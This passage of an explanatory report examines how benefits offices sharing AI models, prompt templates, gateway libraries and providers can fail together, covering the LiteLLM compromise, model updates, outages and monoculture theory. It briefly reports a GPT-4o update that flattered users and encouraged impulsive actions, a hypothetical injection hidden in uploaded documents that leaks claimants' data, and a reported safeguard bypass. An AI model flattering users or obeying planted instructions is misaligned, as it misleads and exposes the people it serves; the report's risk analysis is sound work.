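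Hedden and Raghavan say that their argument depends on places being limited and exclusive. It works roughly as well for college admissions, but not for film awards, because every jury can give its prize to the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Food assistance has no fixed number of places. When a county wrongly rejects an eligible family, no other family gets the money, so each wrong rejection adds to the total harm. A family normally applies in only one county, so the same family won't be rejected by all 100 offices. If the offices' errors are correlated, many different families lose their benefits in the same month.

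## Shared prompts and connecting software

Most of the employers in the pymetrics records used different models, but their applicants played largely the same games. Benefits offices could likewise choose different language models and still share the instructions and software around them. A fault in either can make the offices fail together.

### What lies between the model and the caseworker

A caseworker who uploads a claim supplies only part of what the model receives. The company behind the model or assistant may add standing instructions, called a system prompt, on topics such as tone, safety and tool use. The software vendor adds its own instructions on how to sort claims, often as a prompt template, which *From Prompts to Templates* (2025) defines as fixed text combined with placeholders. A benefits template might contain the income rules and a placeholder for the claim. The software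 inserts the claim and sends the rest of the template unchanged.

One product can contain several such prompts. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) gives the example of a customer support system with separate prompts for routing a request, answering it from retrieved documents, choosing a tool, reviewing safety and writing a summary. A county that buys a similar product might write none of these prompts.

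Other software connects the parts. An agent framework, such as LangChain, runs the steps in order and passes each step's result to the next. A gateway library translates a product's requests into the format that each model provider expects, so the vendor can switch providers without rewriting the product. A tool protocol, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), is a shared format for connecting models to databases and other programs.

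These layers can add a lot of text. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request that 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to their models. They gave every release the same 21-character message. In each agent's latest release, that message made up less than 0.1% of the request. A longer message would have made up a larger share, but the agents still added about 29,000 to 125,000 characters. In Anthropic's Claude Code, tool descriptions made up 77% of the request and the system prompt 13%, so a buyer who reviewed only the system prompt would miss most of the instructions.

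The published version may also be incomplete. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five of Anthropic's published system prompts with leaked versions for the same models. The leaked versions were 6.6 times as long on average, and most of the extra text concerned tools. Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure the leaks are accurate, though four of the five contained at least 76% of the published text.

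### How shared instructions produce shared errors

Leaving chance aside, an office's output depends on four things:

output = f(model, instructions, local data, claim).

If two offices receive similar claims, any of the other three can make them err on the same ones.

Suppose a vendor's template contains an instruction to label a claim "probably over income" if the household's gross monthly income exceeds the limit. Federal rules exempt households with an elderly or disabled member from the gross income limit, but the template omits this exemption. Every office that uses the template will tend to mislabel the same kind of household. A better model may just follow the faulty rule more reliably. Local data might help if the system also consults a county policy manual that includes the exemption, but the model could still follow the template instead.

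Now suppose the missing exemption affects 2% of claims. Each model also always misreads the pay stubs of one payroll company, which account for another 1%. Different models misread different companies' stubs, and different templates leave out different rules. If two offices processed the same claims, their errors would overlap as follows:

| What the offices share | Each office is wrong | Both are wrong on the same claim |
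|---|---|---|
| Model and instructions | 3% of claims | 3% |
| Instructions only | 3% | 2% |
| Model only | 3% | 1% |
| Neither | 3% | 0% |

Each office would measure a 3% error rate in all four cases. If the state bought different models for different counties but sent every county the same template, it would remove only a third of the overlap. The numbers are invented, and using different models would help more if the model caused more of the errors.

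A template also sets details that look harmless, such as the order of the possible labels. Ali compared 24 models' errors on multiple-choice questions and found that the strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. Most of the effect came from one very small model, so this is weak evidence about the models a benefits office would use.

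### How many organizations share instructions

No published study seems to have measured how many organizations in the same line of work give their AI systems the same instructions. Companies and agencies rarely publish theirs. Researchers have instead studied instruction files in public software projects and the system prompts of AI products, but neither is a close substitute for the instructions that organizations use.

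*Beyond the Prompt* (2025) examined 401 public projects that contain rules for Cursor, an AI code editor. Of the lines in those rules, 28.7% were exact duplicates, some of them from community collections of templates. Developers mostly wrote their own project descriptions but more often copied instructions on how the model should behave. If counties did the same, they could have identical instructions for handling a doubtful claim even though their lists of local forms would differ.

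A much larger survey suggests less copying. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular projects and found instruction files in 6,006. Of those, 3.4% shared a paragraph with files from at least two other owners, and 1.0% had a near-copy of another owner's file. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first study could count a stock line about following existing patterns as a duplicate, whereas Zarzycki looked for whole paragraphs.

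Instructions can also share an origin without anyone copying them from another project. In Zarzycki's data, 15.8% of the instruction sets showed signs of being generated automatically, most often by the generator in Claude Code. The web framework Next.js had inserted a block of text into 44 of them. A vendor could similarly add a paragraph to every county's instructions, and each county might still think of the file as its own.

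A copied mistake remains until somebody edits the file. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) found that 67.3% of 12,110 instruction files never changed after creation. Most belonged to small projects with a single contributor. Instruction sets were better maintained in the popular projects that Zarzycki studied, where 81.8% had at least one later edit.

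Vendors have also copied from each other, although mostly within a few groups. Patsakis and colleagues studied 407 system prompts, most of them leaked, from 62 vendors. About half of the five-word sequences in the prompts for two coding assistants, RooCode and Tencent's CodeBuddy, also appeared in the prompt for a third, Cline. The overlap is expected for RooCode, because its developers openly built it from Cline's code.

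Overlap between agents' instructions can disappear quickly. Paixão and colleagues found that in late 2025, up to 90% of the instruction segments in the coding agent OpenCode matched those in OpenAI's Codex. By August 2026, at least 95% of the segments in each of the five agents they studied appeared in none of the other four.

Differently worded prompts can still contain the same instructions. Patsakis and colleagues found pairs of prompts, such as those for Devin and GitHub Copilot's command-line assistant, that were close in meaning but shared almost no text. Two benefits vendors could each write an income rule in their own words and both leave out the same exemption.

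Buying the same product is probably the easiest way for counties to end up with the same instructions, and studies of copying miss this too. If one vendor serves 100 counties with one template, all 100 share it even though no county has copied anything.

### Whether different wording produces different errors

Counties could easily reduce their shared errors by writing their own prompts if rewording the instructions changed which claims a model gets wrong, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

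*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models produced less varied output than people did on the same tasks. Their book reviews, for example, had a narrower range of sentiment than readers' reviews on Goodreads. Varying the prompts did little to diversify a model's output. The models it tested are now old, but *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites several later studies that also found narrow output.

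Similar outputs can still be correct. In the 2024 experiments, the models' programs used fewer kinds of algorithm than human programmers' solutions, but the algorithms tended to be correct and efficient. The programming experiment by Nogueira and colleagues is closer to the counties' problem because it examined failures. Rewording the request made almost no difference there, too.

*On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) offers contrary evidence. The researchers asked several models a total of more than 60 million questions about whether items belonged to a given set. They varied the wording of the question and the order of the set's members, neither of which should affect the answer. The models were wrong only about 1.3% of the time, but the wording and order significantly affected which questions they got wrong.

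These findings may be compatible. Different wording can probably change a model's answer when it is close to the right one, but it can't easily supply a method that the model lacks. With separate prompts, counties might therefore make occasional errors on different claims but still all misread the troublesome pay stubs. An office could test this by running two versions of its instructions on the same old claims and counting the errors that appear under both. Rewording won't restore a missing exemption unless somebody notices the omission and adds the rule.

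### The LiteLLM compromise

Connecting software can fail without any model giving a wrong answer. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway library that developers use to connect their applications to AI services from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). PyPI, the main public source of packages (ready-made components) for the programming language Python, usually records 15 to 20 million LiteLLM installs a week, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

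Many organizations install LiteLLM as part of other software. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly. An organization that installs one of them may not know that it is also installing LiteLLM.

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM with hidden code that stole passwords and access keys. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, say they believe the attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credentials through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner the company used in preparing its releases. LiteLLM had not pinned, or fixed, the version of Trivy it would accept. By this account, the failure cascaded from Trivy to LiteLLM, which then became a common cause of failure for its users.

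Accounts differ on how far the bad versions spread. LiteLLM's executives say the files were available for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably more reliable because it runs the service and quarantined the files itself, and the longer period would explain its higher count. Neither total is a count of affected organizations, since an automated system can download the same package many times a day.

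Exposure depended largely on how organizations installed updates. FutureSearch found that 88% of the packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted the bad versions. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installs fetched the newest version automatically. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), users of its official ready-to-run package were not affected because that package pins the versions of its components. Anyone who had an older version and did not upgrade that day was also unaffected.

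None of this depended on the choice of AI model. Two offices using LiteLLM, one with Claude and the other with a GPT model, could both have lost their keys on the same morning. Testing either model's answers would not have revealed the problem. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every password and key on their systems, so an office might also have had to stop sorting claims by machine while staff replaced them.

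It is much less clear how many organizations suffered serious harm. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, was the first organization to confirm publicly that it was a victim, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. It confirmed a breach and told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. That figure is Mercor's own, and "affected" could mean anything from installing a bad version to losing customer data. *Security Alert* (2026), from Singapore's national supercomputing center (NSCC), and *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, from the Turkish university METU, warned users about the bad versions. These warnings show how widely people used the library, but not that either institution lost anything.

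Six weeks before the attack, a group of finance and technology specialists had described the general problem. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record their view, which was not the Bank's own, that shared dependencies can lead to correlated failures within and between firms, "even where the underlying AI models differ". An organization that checked only for similar models would overlook a shared gateway library.

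The number of benefits offices that such an attack hits at once depends on who installs the software. Suppose a bad version is available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and every installer fetches the newest version once a day at a random time. If each of the 100 counties installs its own copy, each has about an 11% chance of getting the bad version. On average about 11 counties get it, and all 100 almost never do. If a single vendor installs the software for all of them, the average is still about 11, but there is about an 11% chance that all 100 get it together. A vendor with a good security team might pin its versions, and then none of its counties would get the bad one.

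## Updates, withdrawals and outages that reach every user at once

An organization that uses LiteLLM gets a new version only when a person or an automatic process installs it. An office that uses a language model usually installs nothing, because the model runs on the provider's computers. The provider can replace or withdraw the model, or have an outage, without anyone in the county doing anything.

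### How a tested system becomes an untested one

Suppose County A runs 2,000 old claims through its system in January and finds the error rate acceptable. In February a manager signs the assessment. In April the provider puts a newer version of the model behind the same name, and the county's claims start going to the new version. Caseworkers see the same screens. The file still contains January's results, but they describe a model the county no longer uses. If the other 99 counties request the model by the same name, they all switch on the same day, and none of them has tested the new version.

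Whether this happens depends on how the office's software requests the model. It can request a snapshot, whose name typically includes a date or version number, or an alias, which the provider points to its newest version. An alias brings improvements without any work by the office. If a vendor chose the setting, the county may not know which kind of name its software uses.

Providers eventually retire old snapshots, normally after announcing a date, and requests for a retired snapshot then fail. One hundred offices using the same snapshot have only postponed a shared change, because they must all replace it by the same day.

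A provider can also change the serving software that runs a model without changing the model itself. This software routes requests to computers and picks each word using the model's probabilities. A bug in it can make a snapshot's answers worse even though the snapshot's name and parameters stay the same.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so an office that reassessed annually would have missed most of them. OMB tells federal agencies to reassess after significant modifications, but an agency can do this only if it learns of the modification. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium noted that vendors often change their products at short notice and that firms have limited control over these changes. They called this a potential source of correlated risk.

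The best-known evidence that model updates matter, though now old, comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while its performance improved on questions that require several pieces of knowledge.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found an even sharper change. It tested ChatGPT-5 in October 2025 through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, and compared the results with another benchmark run from August. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior as positive behavior. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which suggests that ChatGPT-5 had changed rather than the test.

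### Faults that took days or weeks to find

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT from Thursday, April 24, to Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

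The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. None of its pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI also didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so an office whose staff used ChatGPT that weekend would have had no reason to retest anything.

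Three days is fairly quick, probably because the fault showed up in ordinary conversation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three less visible bugs in the company's serving software that took much longer to find. From August 5, the software sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to computers set up for much longer documents. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of computer. Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

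Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and corrected the routing on September 4, but the correction didn't reach every platform until September 18. On September 12, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that the company had identified the root causes.

A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is hard for one office to notice. If a county sent 1,000 claims in that period, it would expect about eight to be misrouted, and some of those would still get a correct answer. But if the misrouting were random, almost all of 100 such counties would have at least one misrouted claim. In practice it was less evenly spread, because once the first message in a conversation went to the wrong computer, later ones tended to follow.

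An office's exposure to the bugs also depended on how it bought access. The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs didn't reach either platform. Two counties using the same model snapshot can therefore get some protection from using different hosts. But the differences between platforms also slowed the diagnosis, because the reports didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic says its tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

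The best-documented case of 2026 also left the models themselves unchanged. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around them:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long a model works on a problem before it answers. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it at every later step, so Claude seemed forgetful. The company fixed this on April 10.
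- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction that limited most final answers to 100 words. It removed the instruction on April 20, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in quality.

Customers who sent requests directly through the API were not affected. The caching bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without researching it first. Anthropic's account doesn't verify everything in the audit, but the symptoms it describes largely match hers. A county that keeps similar logs might notice a change before its provider explains it.

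All of these accounts come from the companies responsible and cover faults they found and chose to publish. The accounts can't show how many smaller changes nobody noticed.

### When a model disappears

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 p.m. The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It described this as recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

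Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, after 19 days, and to the big cloud platforms later. The harm was probably limited because Anthropic's other models kept working and Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organizations could have come to depend on it. The same order would do far more damage if it applied to a model that 100 offices had used for a year.

The restored system also had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often than before, and blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. An office that had assessed Fable 5 in June would have needed to test it again in July, even though the name was the same.

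The same authority might also be able to restrict a second vendor. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that OpenAI limited the release of its new model GPT-5.6 that month under pressure from the administration. This delayed a new model but took nothing away from existing users, so it is only weak evidence that two vendors could become unavailable at the same time.

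A withdrawal can also affect only one kind of customer. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out existing systems. The dispute was over the company's refusal to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Mondaq's *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products* reports that the government also removed the company from a purchasing schedule that agencies share. The Department of Health and Human Services and several national laboratories were among those that had already tried or adopted Claude.

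*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a California judge ruled against the government in August. In September, however, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon has stopped using the company's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Six months may be enough for one agency to test a replacement, but it is less likely to be enough if every agency needs the same contractors and the same few alternative vendors at the same time.

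### A backup that 100 offices need at once

On the morning of September 3, 2026, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all had outages. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that outages are common but that all three services failing at once is unusual. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed an outage at its Memphis data center and apologized to unnamed "compute partners". Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI but had not said whether its own problems were related, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that no public information confirmed a common cause.

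Grok and Claude began to fail at about 6:30 a.m. Pacific time, and ChatGPT's routing error began at about 7:43. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* describes speculation among some users that people locked out of Grok and Claude had crowded onto ChatGPT. The timing fits, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention extra users, so this outage is not good evidence that one provider's failure overloaded another.

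Access to several vendors does not guarantee that a service will keep working. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from multiple providers, had problems on the morning of the ChatGPT outage and blamed failures of both Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*.

Even a backup vendor that keeps running may not have enough capacity for everyone who switches to it. Suppose each of the 100 benefits offices processes 400 claims a day and has arranged to switch to the same backup vendor, which can handle 2,000 extra claims a day. County A tests the switch on a quiet day, and all 400 claims go through. The other 99 counties get the same result as long as no more than five test on the same day, so every assessment includes a successful test. If all 100 offices had to switch at once, the vendor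 would receive 40,000 extra claims a day.

Then the main vendor fails and 40,000 claims arrive at the backup, which can process 5% of them a day. If it divides its capacity equally, each office gets 20 claims sorted a day, and one day's claims take 20 days to clear. Software often makes this worse by automatically resending failed requests. If every office's software tries each claim up to three more times, the backup could receive nearly 160,000 requests. That would be enough to slow it down for its regular customers too, so the common-mode failure at the main vendor would have started a cascade.

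The state could avoid this by paying for reserved capacity for all 100 offices, but most of that capacity would sit idle in a normal month. A cheaper plan is to reserve enough for a tenth of the claims, use it for households with almost no money, and have caseworkers sort the rest by hand. Both plans require someone to add up the offices' needs.

### Pinning, retesting and staged release

Pinning a model to one snapshot mainly lets an office choose when to change models, at least until the snapshot's retirement date. It protects the office when a provider moves an alias, but it wouldn't have protected against the serving bugs of August 2025, because they affected existing snapshots, or kept Fable 5 running.

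The office can use that time to retest. If an update doubles the rate of wrong answers from 1% to 2%, an office that checks 200 old claims should expect two errors before the update and four after it, a difference that could easily be chance. It would need to check about 2,300 claims on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends first comparing two samples from the unchanged model to see how much the results vary by chance. A tester should also state how large a change the test could have missed. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the models, not the AI system that graded their answers, so asking more questions helped more than a better grader would have. The overall score missed changes concentrated in a few kinds of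 behavior. A county should likewise count wrong rejections separately from other errors and include the troublesome pay stubs in its test claims.

Reasoning settings can also affect what a test finds. Kaplan trained a small model on harmful medical advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers barely changed until 90% of the training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. This was an artificial change to a small model, so it doesn't show that ordinary updates have hidden effects. But an office that tests with long reasoning and runs with short reasoning is testing a different system from the one it uses, and a provider can change the default setting, as happened with Claude Code.

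Retesting prevents exposure to an untested version only if the office keeps the old snapshot running until the test is finished. If an alias moves to a new version on Monday and the test takes two weeks, an office that follows the alias will have used the new version for two weeks before it gets the result.

A third remedy is staged release, in which a small group gets the update first and the others wait. The security company CrowdStrike showed the alternative in July 2024, when it sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Suppose the state divides its 100 offices into ten groups of ten and updates one group every T days. If somebody finds and stops a fault after D days, the number of offices exposed is

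min(100, 10 × ⌈D/T⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The three Claude Code problems lasted 4, 15 and 34 days. Faults that lasted as long would reach this many offices:

| Time until somebody stops the fault | All offices at once | One group a day | One group a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| 15 days | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| 34 days | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Offices in later groups also spend less time with the fault. In the 15-day case, a weekly schedule reduces total exposure from 1,500 office-days to 240.

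The table is too favorable to staging because it assumes that a fault takes equally long to find however many offices have it. Suppose each affected office has a 5% chance per day of noticing the fault. With all 100 offices exposed, somebody almost certainly notices on the first day. With ten exposed, the chance is only 40% a day but 97% over the first week, so the fault will usually stop at ten offices. A subtler fault, with a 0.1% chance of discovery per office per day, has about an even chance of going unnoticed for four weeks, by which time 40 offices have it.

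Small trials also miss problems that nobody checks for. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on a small number of users, and Anthropic normally releases changes to small groups first. Including a mix of counties in the state's first group would help, because ten small rural offices might never receive a pay stub from the payroll company that causes trouble. A fault that depends on a very rare document could still go unnoticed in all ten groups.

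The provider controls the timing of changes to its own serving software. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", or waiting times, for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. The state can stage only the changes it controls, such as a move from one snapshot to another while both are available. If it moves one group a week, the last group moves 63 days after the first. If the provider gives 60 days' notice before retiring the old snapshot, the state can't finish in time, even if it skips testing. During the move, similar families may get different answers because their counties run different versions.

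Delay does the most harm when the update fixes a security hole. Suppose instructions hidden in an uploaded document can trick the old version into revealing claimants' personal data. On a weekly schedule, the last ten offices stay vulnerable nine weeks longer than the first ten, and the offices wait a total of 450 office-weeks for the fix. Attackers may learn about the hole from the fix and target offices that haven't received it yet. Pinning software versions spared some LiteLLM users from the bad versions in March, but it would also delay a needed fix.

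Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe ways around its safeguards as soon as it has confirmed their severity. The state could similarly send urgent security fixes to every office at once and roll out other updates in stages. But a security fix can change how a model treats harmless requests, as Fable 5's new classifier did, so a faulty fix would reach all 100 offices on the same day.

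## Why organizations leave shared failure out, and the case for sharing a model

A county could read about all these incidents and still leave shared failure out of its risk assessment. It may not know who else uses its model, or it may not bear the losses that a joint failure causes elsewhere. Or its managers may expect to be blamed less for a failure that everyone shares.

It matters which explanation is right because each calls for a different remedy. If the county only lacks information, learning that the other 99 offices use the same model should make it more careful, but if its managers mainly fear blame, the same news may reassure them. The evidence is mostly indirect, and much of it comes from banking, where economists have studied joint failure for longer.

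### What an office cannot see

An office knows its own vendor and may know which model the product runs on. To judge shared failure, it also needs to know which other organizations use that model, and whether those it would call for help are among them. Providers know a lot about this but publish little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the 2025 edition added questions and companies, which may explain part of the fall. The use and impact of released models were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

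Even bank regulators, which have more power to demand information than a county does, struggle to track AI use. The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, reported that authorities' monitoring of AI in finance is at an early stage and has gaps in its data. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the board called reliance on outside suppliers and correlations across markets "particularly difficult to monitor".

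Missing information explains why an office can't put a number on ρ, but not why it doesn't ask about shared failure at all. A county can ask its vendor how many other counties it serves, and 100 offices in one state could compare suppliers by email in an afternoon.

### Losses that fall on other offices

In the earlier outage example, the backup vendor can take 2,000 extra claims a day, just enough for five offices. Suppose five offices have arranged to switch to it, and a sixth does the same. If the main vendor fails, the six offices send 2,400 claims a day, and each has about 67 left over. The sixth office has added 400 claims a day to the total backlog, but it would count only its own share in its assessment, 67 at most, because the other 333 belong to the other five offices.

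Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, describe the same problem among banks. A bank that becomes more like its competitors raises their risk by making joint failures more likely, but it has no reason to take that added risk into account. *Systemic risk shifting in financial networks* adds a motive for seeking joint failure. Under limited liability, a bank's owners can lose no more than they invested. In the paper's model, a bank can raise the value of its shares by taking the same risks as the banks it deals with. They then fail together, so when the bank survives, the banks that owe it money tend to survive too.

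A county has no shareholders, but it doesn't bear all the harm from its failures either, because much of it falls on the families who lose their food money. Insurers have more reason to care about shared failures, because an insurer that covers many users of the same model may have to pay all their claims at once.

This can't fully explain the omission, because some of the extra harm from a joint failure falls on the office's own residents. In the recovery example, County A's families wait ten weeks instead of two when the neighboring county has no caseworkers to lend. An office that cared only about its own residents should still want to know how likely a joint failure is.

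### Failing in company

Suppose a manager expects 10 units of blame for a failure in one county alone, but only 2 for a failure in every county. A little-known model has a 1% chance of failing, and the model that every other county uses has a 2% chance. The expected blame is 0.1 units for the little-known model and 0.04 for the popular one, so the manager is better off with the popular model even though it is twice as likely to fail.

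Goodhart and Wagner mention research on this kind of incentive in finance, where managers who do badly alongside their peers are unlikely to lose their jobs. They also point out that governments tend to rescue banks that fail together. The Minneapolis Fed's *Too correlated to fail* describes a hypothetical in which banks can lend to homebuyers in only two states, Florida and New York, one of which will have many defaults. A careful bank would split its loans between the two. But if every bank lends only in Florida and the defaults happen there, the government has a strong incentive to bail them all out, so a bank that expects a bailout has less reason to split its loans.

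Something similar could happen with benefits offices. A state can penalize one county for a backlog, but if all 100 counties have the same backlog, it will probably extend the deadlines. The lighter blame is partly fair, because a failure is weaker evidence that a manager was careless when 99 others made the same choice. But it can still leave managers without a strong reason to prepare.

Of the three explanations, this one has the least direct support outside finance. It is also hard to distinguish from the more innocent explanation that managers choose a popular model because its popularity suggests that it works. Official advice can also push organizations toward the same choice. Goodhart and Wagner complain that bank regulators encourage "best practice", which, taken to the extreme, would give every bank the same system for managing risk.

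### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

Even organizations that are well informed and bear their own losses can end up worse off by sharing an algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available.

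A small invented case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there is one outstanding applicant among thousands of ordinary ones. The algorithm puts that person first 80% of the time, and each firm's own evaluator does so 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's. A ranking that misses the outstanding applicant puts them somewhere far down the list. A firm's chance of hiring them is then:

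| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they have the same list, so the outstanding applicant goes to whichever firm chooses first. Each firm's chance is half of 80%, or 40%. If a firm uses its own evaluator against a rival with the algorithm, it has a 60% chance when it chooses first. When it chooses second, it gets the applicant only if the algorithm missed them and its own evaluator finds them. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, so the firm's average chance is 36%.

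A firm gains by adopting the algorithm whether or not its rival does. But when both adopt it, each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant falls from 42% to 40%. Two independent evaluators both miss that applicant 16% of the time, while the shared algorithm misses 20% of the time, and the second firm can't correct the mistake because it uses the same algorithm. A firm that went back to its own evaluator while its rival kept the algorithm would lower its chance further, to 36%.

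In this case, the trap exists only if the algorithm's accuracy is between 75% and 84%. Above 84%, both firms are better off sharing. Below 75%, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do better with its own evaluator.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved more generally that, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though it leaves them worse off together. The theorem holds under two conditions. One is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that the firm choosing second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

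The losses in their numerical examples are small. When three firms choose among four candidates whose quality varies between 0 and 1, the average quality of each firm's hire is about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example, the loss is about 4%. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect, and under another, a firm can do better with its rival's ranking than with a separate, equally accurate one.

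In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026; a different Kleinberg) proved a limit on how large the loss can get, for any number of firms and any number of shared or private rankings. When no firm can gain by changing its own choice, the people hired are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible arrangement. In the invented case, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other to use its own evaluator. Together they then find the outstanding applicant 92% of the time, so the guaranteed minimum is 46%. The firms actually end up at 80%.

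The proof compares the people the firms actually hire with those they would hire under the best arrangement. Under the actual arrangement, an earlier firm may already have taken some of the people in the second group. If those people account for at least half of the best arrangement's value, the actual hires are worth at least that much. Otherwise, at least half the value lies in people who are still available when the firm that would hire them chooses. Each firm could then get someone at least as good, on average, by switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the actual hires must already be worth at least half the best total.

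The guarantee depends on the rankings being reasonably fair, meaning that for any two candidates, a ranking must be at least as likely to order them correctly as incorrectly, whoever else is on the list. If a ranking can be up to twice as likely to reverse a pair as to get it right, the possible loss grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 5. With no limit on such biases, it can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets like this. That is fair for averages, though a loss of half would be serious for most employers. The bound also gives no extra weight to months when everything goes wrong at once.

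Benefits offices don't have this problem because they don't compete for families. County A's claims don't get worse when County B sorts its own first. The offices' problem is closer to that of banks.

### Banks that spread their risks in the same way

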